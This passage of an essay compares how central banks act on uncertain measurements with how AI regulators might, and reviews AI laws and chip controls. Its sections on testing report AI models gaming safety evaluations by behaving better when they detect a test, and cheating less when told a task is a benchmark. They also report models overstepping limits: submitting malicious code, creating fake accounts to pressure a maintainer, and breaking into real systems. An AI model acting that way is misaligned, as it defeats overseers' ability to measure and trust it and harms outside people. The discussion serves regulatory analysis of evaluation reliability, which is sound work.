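Twenty years later, the Federal Reserve made the opposite measurement error, but it caused no harm. By mid-1996, unemployment was below the Fed's estimate of the natural rate at the time, and many officials wanted to raise interest rates before inflation appeared. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chair, suspected that new technology was allowing the economy to grow faster without raising prices.

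Powell summarizes Greenspan's strategy as asking the committee to wait one more meeting, then start raising rates if there were clearer signs of inflation. The committee raised its rate only once between mid-1996 and late 1998, and inflation fell. Economists now think that unemployment fell below its natural rate only later in that period, and that the labor market still had slack in 1996.

Greenspan could wait with little risk because people expected inflation to stay low. If he had been wrong, prices would have risen a little and the committee could have responded within weeks. In the 1970s, people already expected inflation to rise, so each year of delay made it more painful to bring down.

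The success was not complete. Powell notes that before the two most recent recessions, one of which followed the collapse of technology shares in 2000, the dangerous excesses appeared mainly in financial markets rather than in inflation. A policymaker who waits for one warning sign may miss damage that appears elsewhere.

### The European Central Bank in 2011

In spring 2011, euro area inflation was close to 3 percent, and the European Central Bank (ECB) aimed for just under 2 percent. Most of the excess came from rising oil and food prices. The bank worried that firms and workers would build these increases into other prices and wages, so it raised its main interest rate from 1 to 1.25 percent in April and to 1.5 percent in July.

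The euro area was also in a government debt crisis. Greece and Ireland had already needed rescue loans, and Portugal asked for one the day before the April increase. By the autumn the area was in recession. The ECB reversed both increases in November and December, after Mario Draghi became its president. Unemployment still rose from about 10 percent in 2011 to about 12 percent in 2013, and by the end of 2014 prices were falling.

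Critics argue that the ECB's interest rate increases made borrowing more expensive for countries that were already struggling. They say the increases also signaled to investors that the ECB was focused on inflation, when the more urgent question was whether it would support the governments and banks in trouble.

But two small rate increases that lasted only months can't explain most of such a long recession. By the usual rules of thumb, they would have reduced output by a few tenths of a percent. The debt crisis did much more damage, and so did the spending cuts and tax rises that governments made in response. Defenders of the ECB can also point out that inflation stayed above 2 percent until early 2013.

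The ECB's slowness to calm the debt crisis probably did more harm than its rate increases. In July 2012, Draghi promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and the bank soon announced a programme to buy the bonds of countries in trouble. Borrowing costs in Spain and Italy fell sharply, although the ECB never bought any bonds under the programme. As in Mississippi, a believable promise of help was cheap because much of the danger came from investors' fear that no help would come.

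### The late response of 2021 and 2022

The ECB raised rates in response to a temporary increase in prices, and ten years later both it and the Federal Reserve waited too long to raise them during a more lasting one. American inflation passed 5 percent in mid-2021, but the Federal Reserve did not start raising rates until March 2022, and inflation peaked at 9.1 percent that June. The ECB first raised rates in July 2022, and euro area inflation reached 10.6 percent that October.

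The Federal Reserve and the ECB had both expected inflation to fade as factories and ports recovered from the pandemic. In August 2021, the Federal Reserve's chair warned that if a central bank raises rates in response to temporary price increases, the harm comes after the need has passed. That fairly describes the ECB's mistake in 2011. Inflation had also been below both banks' targets for most of the previous decade, and both had promised to finish buying bonds before raising rates, which made it harder to change course quickly.

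Waiting to raise interest rates made policy much looser as inflation rose. When inflation rises from 2 to 7 percent and the interest rate stays at zero, the real cost of borrowing falls from −2 to −7 percent. Schnabel also pointed out that euro-area consumers' average medium-term inflation forecast had risen from 3 percent to almost 5 percent within a year.

Central banks then had to act quickly. The Federal Reserve raised its benchmark rate by more than 5 percentage points in 16 months, which greatly reduced the value of older bonds that paid little interest. Silicon Valley Bank, which owned many of these bonds, failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

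The counter-argument is that much of the inflation was temporary. By June 2023, American inflation had fallen to 3 percent, while unemployment was 3.6 percent, the same as a year earlier. Schnabel had expected that bringing down inflation might do even more economic harm than in the 1980s if it became entrenched, but American unemployment came nowhere near its 1982 level. Bernanke and the economist Olivier Blanchard estimated in 2023 that energy, food and shortages had caused most of the early rise in American prices, and that the tight labour market became important only later.

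Inflation might have lasted longer if central banks had not raised rates, so its fall doesn't prove that they could safely have done nothing. But higher rates can't produce natural gas or microchips, and they take a year or more to have their full effect on prices. Raising rates earlier would probably have lowered the peak without preventing the surge.

The two episodes test the advice to assume that inflation is persistent when its persistence is unknown. The advice would have been right in 2021, but in 2011 the ECB roughly followed it and the inflation was temporary. The direct harm of the 2011 mistake was small because the rate increases were small and the bank soon reversed them. The harm would have been larger if the ECB had raised rates as forcefully as it did in 2022, because the euro area had many weak banks and governments. The advice does not account for how much strain the economy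 is already under.

### How an AI regulator could make a crisis worse

An AI regulator could repeat the St. Louis Reserve Bank's mistake by withholding help when people most need it. Suppose criminals use AI models to attack hospitals, and an agency responds by suspending access to every model with strong hacking skills. Hospitals could no longer use those models to defend themselves, but criminals who had already downloaded one would keep it. An exemption for hospitals would not help much if it took three months to obtain, just as a loan did little for a bank in a panic if the bank had to tie up safe assets worth twice as much as the loan.

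The comparison has limits. Fear drives a bank run, so a promise of cash can end it before anyone spends the money, but a vulnerability in a hospital's software remains until someone repairs it, whatever the government promises.

The rate rise of October 1931 shows the risk of using one rule against two dangers. A government worried about foreign spies might order developers to keep the details of their models secret, but this could also keep out the independent researchers who find dangerous faults. A second measure, such as giving vetted researchers access at a secure site, would deal with the danger of undetected faults, which secrecy makes worse.

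The recession of 1937 shows why somebody should assess the combined effect of AI rules. Frontier developers already answer to several American states and the European Union. Even if each authority took a small step and checked its own results carefully, the total burden on a developer could become much larger than any of them intended. Each authority could also leave a danger alone because it assumed that another was dealing with it.

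### What a central bank has that an AI regulator lacks

Greenspan could wait one more meeting because the next was about six weeks away and new figures on prices and jobs arrived every month. An AI agency may see only a few serious incidents a year, and a developer can publish a dangerous model between reports. The ECB also reversed both rate increases within five months of the second, faster than most legislatures could repeal a law.

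Central banks can also study many past cycles. The United States has had about a dozen recessions since the Second World War, with detailed records of each. Even so, economists disagree about what caused the recession of 1937 and whether policy in the 1970s was too active or too weak. AI regulators have no completed cycle to study, and the first one is unlikely to show clearly whether their rules worked.

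Researchers could use Richardson and Troost's method to study local uses of AI. If Utah's prescription system spreads, for instance, they could compare patients just inside the state with similar patients just outside it. The comparison would be most convincing if the states had chosen their policies before anything went wrong. The method would not work for laws on frontier models, because a developer usually sells the same model on both sides of a state border.

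The historical record is also a biased sample. Historians study these episodes because they ended badly, and a crisis that a central bank prevents may never be recorded as one. In 2008 and 2009, the Federal Reserve lent heavily to banks and other financial firms. Engemann's *Banking Panics of 1931-33* contrasts this with the passivity of the 1930s and quotes Bernanke, who by then chaired the Federal Reserve, crediting "speedy and forceful actions" with stopping the panic. Bernanke was judging his own work, but a fair assessment of forceful policy would have to include such cases. The Depression shows that passivity can be disastrous, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

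It is also not obvious what a forceful response to AI would be. Central banks respond forcefully to a bank run by lending more and to inflation by lending less. An advocate of strict AI rules who cites the Depression must therefore also explain why the emergency calls for restricting AI rather than getting defences to the people who need them.

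## How should a regulator respond to measurements it cannot trust?

A regulator that doubts a measurement should use it to estimate the true level of risk, then respond in full to that estimate. The examples so far assumed the regulator could observe the gap of 10 directly. In practice it has to infer the gap from tests, incident reports and companies' accounts of their own models, much as officials in the 1970s had to infer how much spare capacity the economy had.

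### Shrinking the reading

Statisticians call this kind of inference *signal extraction*. Suppose that a reading equals the true gap plus random noise that has nothing to do with the gap. The best estimate is then:

estimate = normal level + w × (reading − normal level)

w = variance of the true gap / (variance of the true gap + variance of the noise)

The weight w is the share of the variance in readings that comes from real differences in risk. If real differences and noise contribute equally, w is one half, so with a normal level of zero, a reading of 10 gives an estimate of 5. A very high reading usually reflects both high risk and noise that happened to push the reading up, and the formula corrects for the expected effect of the noise. Similarly, the student with the top mark in one exam tends to do a little worse in the next, because the top mark usually owes something to luck.

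In a background paper for the Federal Reserve's 2025 strategy review, Garga and colleagues describe a two-stage approach to policy that Lars Svensson and Michael Woodford set out in 2003. The policymaker first estimates the state of the economy, giving less weight to noisier indicators. The policymaker then acts as if the estimate were certain, so the noise affects only the first stage.

Attenuation, by contrast, comes from doubt about the rule's effect. In the earlier example of Brainard's formula, each unit of the rule removes 2 units of risk on average, and the doubt about that effect, s, is 1. The table shows the best response to a reading of 10 when the noise is as large as the real variation.

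| What the regulator doubts | Best response |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| Only the rule's effect | 4 |
| Only the reading | 2.5 |
| Both | 2 |

Signal extraction can also lead to a stronger response, which attenuation in Brainard's basic model never does. Suppose the last few models were dangerous, so the normal level is 10, and a new model gets a reading of 0. The estimate is again 5 because the earlier models' record still counts, so the regulator should respond with 2.5 units of its rule, although the reading alone would justify none.

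### How central banks handle doubtful numbers

How much weight a regulator should give a measurement depends on how noisy it is, and policymakers can misjudge the noise too. In *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, Orphanides and Williams (2003) tested interest-rate rules in a model of the American economy. They found that underestimating how badly natural rates are measured does significantly more harm than overestimating it.

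Signal extraction gives the same asymmetry. Suppose the true gap has a variance of 100 and the noise has a variance of 400, but the regulator believes the noise variance is also 100. The regulator then gives the reading a weight of one half instead of the correct one fifth. Its expected loss is 125, compared with 80 for the right weight and 100 for ignoring the reading. The opposite mistake, using one fifth when one half is right, raises the loss only from 50 to 68. A regulator unsure how noisy its tests are should therefore lean towards assuming more noise.

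Some central bank researchers would leave the doubtful number out. A *difference rule* changes the interest rate according to inflation and the change in unemployment, so the bank doesn't need to know the natural rate of unemployment. If unemployment rises from 5.5 to 6 percent, it has risen by half a point whether the natural rate is 4.5 or 6. Orphanides and Williams (2005) found in *Monetary Policy with Imperfect Knowledge* that such rules do well when both the bank and the public are still learning how the economy works. Rules that compare unemployment with its natural rate did very poorly if economists had tuned them on the assumption of perfect knowledge.

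Difference rules also perform well when the regulator has the wrong model. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty*, took the best difference rule from one of four models and found that it came close to the best in each of the other three. More complicated rules typically did badly outside the model they were designed for.

Tracking changes in a measurement instead of its level helps only if the error persists. A constant error cancels out when the regulator subtracts one reading from the next, but independent errors give the change twice the noise variance of a single reading. The change is less noisy than a single reading only when the correlation between successive errors is above one half. Errors in estimating the natural rate easily meet that condition, since officials made the same error for years.

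Garga and colleagues add that difference rules move slowly and tend to do worse when the outlook changes fast. That is a serious drawback for AI if METR is right that one leading company is improving its models about twice as fast as before. An AI rule based only on changes would also never correct a bad starting level. A central bank's difference rule avoids this because the interest rate keeps rising until inflation is back on target. For AI, the nearest equivalent to inflation would be a count of real incidents, which the regulator could compare with an acceptable number.

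A third approach is to use several indicators at once, as Powell said the Federal Reserve does when it judges the labour market. If two tests with equally large, independent errors both give a reading of 10, the estimate rises from 5 to 6.7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to 5.7. If both tests always make the same error, the second adds no information. A regulator should therefore prefer tests that fail for different reasons, even if each is a little less accurate.

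### How well do tests measure the danger of AI?

Many safety tests put a model in an invented situation and record what it does, but models now often suspect that they are being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 96 percent of runs, Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model it examined before release, considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this as part of a wider decline in what overseers can see.

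Models from more than one company can recognise safety tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports on work by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory that placed Chinese models in fictional scenarios threatening their goals or their continued operation. Within a few months, the share that recognised the test rose from almost none to nearly the American level. Claude 4.5 Opus scored close to 80 percent on this measure.

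A model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same either way. Anthropic's figures come closer to what a regulator needs. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company used tools that examine a model's internal activity during audits. In 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, a judge linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. A regulator can't correct the test results without knowing which way awareness shifted them.

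Reading a model's written reasoning offers a partial check, but this too is getting harder. ifeng Tech, a Chinese outlet, reports that in the AISI study OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Written reasoning reveals less as models become able to work out more without it. In the study's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties oversight depends on are weakening faster than they had expected. A discount that was right for last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's, and discounting too little is more harmful than discounting too much.

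Regulators also rely on companies' overall judgments. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) as "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, notes that the earlier rating was "very low". It adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Such scores give only a lower bound on a model's ability.

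METR reviewed the misalignment rating in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

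Anthropic's internal report and the review of it by Jurkovic and colleagues do not count as two independent readings of "low". The reviewers worked only from that report, so they would probably have overlooked any problem that Anthropic overlooked. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. The review is more useful for its estimate of the noise, which the reviewers consider large.

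How long the rating stays valid also depends on why they agree. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much harm, it will rise as the models become more capable, even if nothing else changes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught them to do well on the published tests.

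### Counting computing power

Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, avoids some of these problems. A developer can estimate it before training the model, and the model's behavior doesn't affect it. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's law sets the threshold for frontier models at 10^26.

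Compute is easy to count but measures danger only indirectly. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for the system underlying its January 2025 model, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one, yet the model came close to OpenAI's best.

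Training compute also increasingly understates what a model can do, because better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. The regulator could keep lowering the compute threshold to compensate, but by Epoch AI's estimate, the right correction after two years could be anywhere from a factor of 3 to 28, and a lower threshold would cover many more harmless models.

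Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for compute thresholds to work. That year, the governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection, but not to determine what their developers must do. Such a rough measure is better used as a filter. The EU partly follows this approach, since the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is not so dangerous, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

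### Why good news deserves a bigger discount

Signal extraction shrinks high and low readings by the same proportion because it assumes the noise is random. But if a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, the errors make it look safer than it is.

Suppose that a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If it doesn't notice that it is being tested, it misbehaves 80 percent of the time if it is dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it is safe. If it does notice, it behaves well whether it is dangerous or safe. The table shows what the regulator should believe after each result.

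| Share of tests that the model notices | Chance it is dangerous after good behaviour | Chance it is dangerous after bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 89% |
| 50% | 39% | 89% |
| 90% | 48% | 89% |

If a model behaves well whenever it notices that it is being tested, good behaviour becomes much weaker evidence that it is safe. Bad behaviour is still just as informative, because it happens only when the model hasn't noticed the test. If every choice that Anthropic linked to test awareness were a change for the better, awareness would have improved the model's behaviour in 43 percent of cases, and a clean result would leave a 37 percent chance that the model is dangerous, instead of 18 percent.

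*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some direct evidence of this bias. peralice gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat, then added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took only a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

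If the result holds up, it is also a reason not to base rules on changes in test results. Cheating fell by 46 percentage points from one model to the next with the added line, but by only 23 without it. A regulator that tracked only recognisable tests would have seen twice the real improvement, because the measurement error grew between the two measurements.

In July 2026, during an AISI hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Newer models behaved better when researchers recreated the situation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. Better training would have made the models less dangerous, whereas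 awareness of the test would have lowered only the measured danger.

### Tests that make a model look worse

Some tests overstate the risk from a public model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, running with its cyber safeguards off and its internet access on, went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21 percent, with a margin of error from about 11 to 35 percent. It is not an estimate of how often the public version would do the same. Switching safeguards off is standard in tests of hacking ability, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

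How much to discount such a result depends on whose use of the model the regulator is assessing. The reading is too high for ordinary customers, who use the model with its safeguards on, but it needs no discount for safeguards when the concern is a thief who steals the weights and removes them. A regulator also can't simply subtract what the safeguards are supposed to stop. The ai.rud.is post mentions an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's automated filters that the company had previously missed. If a filter stops 95 percent of harmful requests but fails completely for one month a year, the average risk is more than two and a half times what the 95 percent figure suggests.

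A model may also misbehave in a test because it thinks nothing there is real, though this is a weaker excuse than it sounds. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often gave invalid reasons for deciding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

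The best evidence that tests can exaggerate danger comes from an OpenAI paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one both changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

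This seems to contradict peralice's result, but the line peralice added also hinted at the test's purpose by describing the benchmark as a measure of behaviour. Both results fit the idea that a model responds to what the examiner appears to want. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill may ignore a warning to finish the task, while one that recognises the safety test may behave better than usual. The bias can therefore make a model look more or less safe than it is, and the regulator has to measure it for each test. For tests that openly look for bad behaviour, the regulator should still discount reassuring results more than worrying ones.

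### What better measurement is worth

Better measurement can reduce the regulator's expected loss more than better knowledge of the rule. The table shows the expected loss when the regulator makes the best use of what it knows, in the earlier case where the true gap and the noise each have a variance of 100.

| What the regulator knows | Loss if s is half of k | Loss if s equals k |
|---|---|---|
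| Noisy reading, uncertain rule | 60 | 75 |
| Perfect reading, uncertain rule | 20 | 50 |
| Noisy reading, known rule | 50 | 50 |

With moderate doubt about the rule, a perfect reading reduces the loss by 40 and perfect knowledge of the rule reduces it by 10. If s is as large as k, each reduces the loss by 25. Having both would eliminate the loss, so each becomes more valuable once the regulator has the other.

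A measurement has no value, however, if the regulator would make the same decision whatever the result. For the model that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, suppose that holding it back causes a loss of 10 if it is safe, and releasing it causes a loss of 30 if it is dangerous. Without a test, the regulator should hold the model, for an expected loss of 5. A test that the model never detects reduces the expected loss to 3.5, because the regulator can release a model that passes. If the model detects more than about 13 percent of tests, a model that passes is still too likely to be dangerous to release, so the regulator should hold every model, whether or not it passes.

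Developers of safe models would then lose the most, because their models would be held every time if they often recognise the test, but only one time in ten if they don't notice it. This gives those developers a strong reason to help build tests that models can't recognise, provided the regulator holds models when the evidence is poor. If the regulator releases models by default, developers are better off with a test that every model passes.

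The effort needed for some improvements looks small next to these losses. OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between tests and real use, which would let it correct test results for common behaviour. Researchers can also run each test with and without a statement of its purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and treat the difference as an estimate of the bias. Neither method requires the regulator to experiment with its rules. Garga and colleagues note that the benefits of such experiments are often small for central banks.

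Preparing for outside review can also reveal errors before the reviewers find any. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It discovered only while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

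These methods work best for behaviour that happens often enough to count. Hsu and Arnesen could compare tests with real use because their models encounter warnings and restrictions every day. Nobody can make that comparison for a kind of attempt to escape human control that has never happened outside a test, so the regulator's estimate of how far to discount test results is least reliable for the danger it most needs to measure.

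## What happened when governments acted on AI under uncertainty?

Since 2022, governments have blocked a chatbot, restricted the sale of AI chips, passed laws on advanced models and forced a company to switch off its two newest models. They acted without good measurements of the danger, and in most cases there is little evidence of the effects either. Even in the best-studied case, Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT, researchers disagree about whether losing access helped or hurt programmers.

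### Italy's block of ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT went offline there on April 1. The Garante said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting masses of personal data to train its models. It announced an investigation at the same time, so it acted before it knew whether OpenAI had broken the law or how much harm anyone had suffered.

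Italy's block cut the whole country off from ChatGPT, but it was easy to undo, and the service returned four weeks later. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI had promised to make its privacy policy easier to find and to give EU citizens a new form for opting out of training on their data. The block did not change what OpenAI's models had already learned from Italians' data.

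*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used Italy's block of ChatGPT as a natural experiment, comparing more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France through records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to publish a new version of their software, but they then recovered. This was the only significant result among four measures of output for two groups of users. In eight independent tests, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

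*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), the final version of the study, covered more than 36,000 programmers and added Spain. It found no overall effect on output, although Italians resolved fewer reported bugs and requests. Programmers with newer accounts, a proxy for less experience, were about 10 percent more likely to record any output in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their code. Possible explanations are that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with faulty answers or distracting them.

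A separate study of the block, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that productivity immediately fell by 8.7 percent.

Many Italians also got round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, and in use of Tor, an anonymous browsing network. The studies treat programmers who used these tools as blocked, so they may understate the effect of losing access. If a third of programmers got round the block, an average fall of 8.7 percent would mean a fall of about 13 percent for the rest.

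None of this research measured privacy, which the block was meant to protect. Economists could measure the lost output by comparing Italy with neighbouring countries, because the loss was confined to Italy. The same comparison would be a poor way to measure the privacy benefit, because OpenAI offered its new form to people throughout the EU.

After three years of proceedings, it also remains unclear whether the Garante was legally right, although its four-week block changed what OpenAI offered its users. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and OpenAI appealed to the Tribunale di Roma (2026). The court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with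 privacy law.

### California's veto and second attempt

California's legislature passed its first bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have needed a safety plan before training, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as helping someone build a mass-casualty weapon.

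Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He also warned that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

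Newsom's second point soon gained support when DeepSeek's model came close to matching OpenAI's best using far less computing power than the bill's threshold. The demand for evidence is harder to defend as a reason to have no law, because developers hold most of the evidence and had no duty to share it.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended public disclosure, outside checks, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, follows much of this advice but doesn't require outside audits.

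SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 calculations and places most of its duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

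The second law is a much smaller step because the state can't use it to stop a release. It also depends less on setting the right threshold. If the threshold is too low, the developer of a harmless model writes some unnecessary reports, whereas under SB 1047 it would also have paid for audits and risked having to withhold the model. A threshold that is too high is still a problem because the state may learn nothing about a dangerous model below it.

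The law has been in force only since January 2026, and its first year has provided more evidence about its wording than about its effect on safety. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the group had misread an ambiguous passage. The law holds companies to their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to word those frameworks vaguely.

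The law also lets companies rewrite their frameworks if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. It therefore did not stop Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause development that same month. The public at least received an explanation, but Anthropic had publicly explained such changes before any law required it to.

The definition of a critical incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model counts only under certain conditions. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company may not have had to tell California. Incident reports are also confidential, and the state's first public summary is not due until January 2027. A low number of reported incidents could mean that the models are safe or that the definition excludes most of what goes wrong.

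### Europe's early law and later deadlines

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The law bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of a medical device. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act took effect in August 2024. The bans were due to apply from February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, and the high-risk rules from August 2026 or August 2027.

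The EU kept to the first two dates. But in November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules because the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready (Cooley, 2026). The amending law appeared in the EU's official journal at what the Spanish law firm Garrigues (2026) calls "the very last minute", on July 24, 2026, nine days before the original deadline.

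The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the deadline for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Its two main stated reasons are delays in the standards and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Together, these delays had made compliance more burdensome than the EU expected.

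Both reasons reflect the EU's doubt about how its own rule would work, and neither is new evidence that high-risk AI is safer than legislators had believed. In Brainard's model, a policymaker with this kind of doubt should take a smaller step. A hospital supplier that doesn't know what counts as adequate testing might spend heavily on the wrong tests or stop selling in Europe. But the EU was partly responsible for this doubt, because it had set deadlines that depended on unfinished work.

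The amendment also tightened the law by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Systems not intended for this purpose are exempt if the companies behind them take adequate precautions. The harm was already familiar, and the EU could describe what it wanted companies to prevent, so it had less reason to wait for standards.

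Under the original proposal, the delay worked somewhat like a trigger law. The high-risk rules would have taken effect a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on a final date at the latest. The final law sets fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for these more easily, but the rules may again take effect before the standards are ready. Under the law, the Commission is supposed to have the necessary support in place in time, though nothing prevents another postponement.

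The delay also gives companies longer to exploit an exemption. If a company puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to rush products out and then avoid improving them, much as the North Carolina landowners cut their pines before the woodpeckers arrived. The incentive is probably weak for software that needs frequent redesign and stronger for AI in machines that stay the same for years.

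The high-risk rules have never applied, so nobody can yet measure how well they protect people. Researchers could only study what companies did to prepare. Because the deadline moved, companies that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained little from being early, and those that bet on a delay were right. Both may expect the next deadline to move too. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later, so their effect is also largely unknown.

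### Chip controls that keep changing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to slow Chinese development of AI with military uses. The US government did not know how much the restrictions would slow China or whether they would lead China to make better chips of its own.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security broadened its chip export controls in 2023. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. It would also have controlled exports of some model weights.

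The Trump administration announced in a press release that May that it would neither enforce nor keep the rule, but this left the rule on the books. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, was still considering the announcement's legal status. Its *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) addresses whether the withdrawal falls under the law that lets Congress review new regulations. The withdrawal also made it unclear whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The bureau confirmed on May 31, 2026, that they did.

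By then the administration had also relaxed the controls. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The chips would first pass through the United States for testing and would presumably face a 25 percent tariff there, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. The bureau used to presume that it would refuse licences to export certain advanced chips to China, but now it decides case by case. An exporter may send China no more than half as many chips of a given type as it has sold for use in the United States, and must show that American customers will not face delays. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. The relaxation is fairly cautious,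 and the bureau expected only about 100 more licence applications a year.

In November the bureau tightened the rules again, this time to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in other countries over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide companies based in China or other listed places with more computing power than roughly 760 H200 chips. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the final user is an American company that qualifies for an exemption. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the press release.

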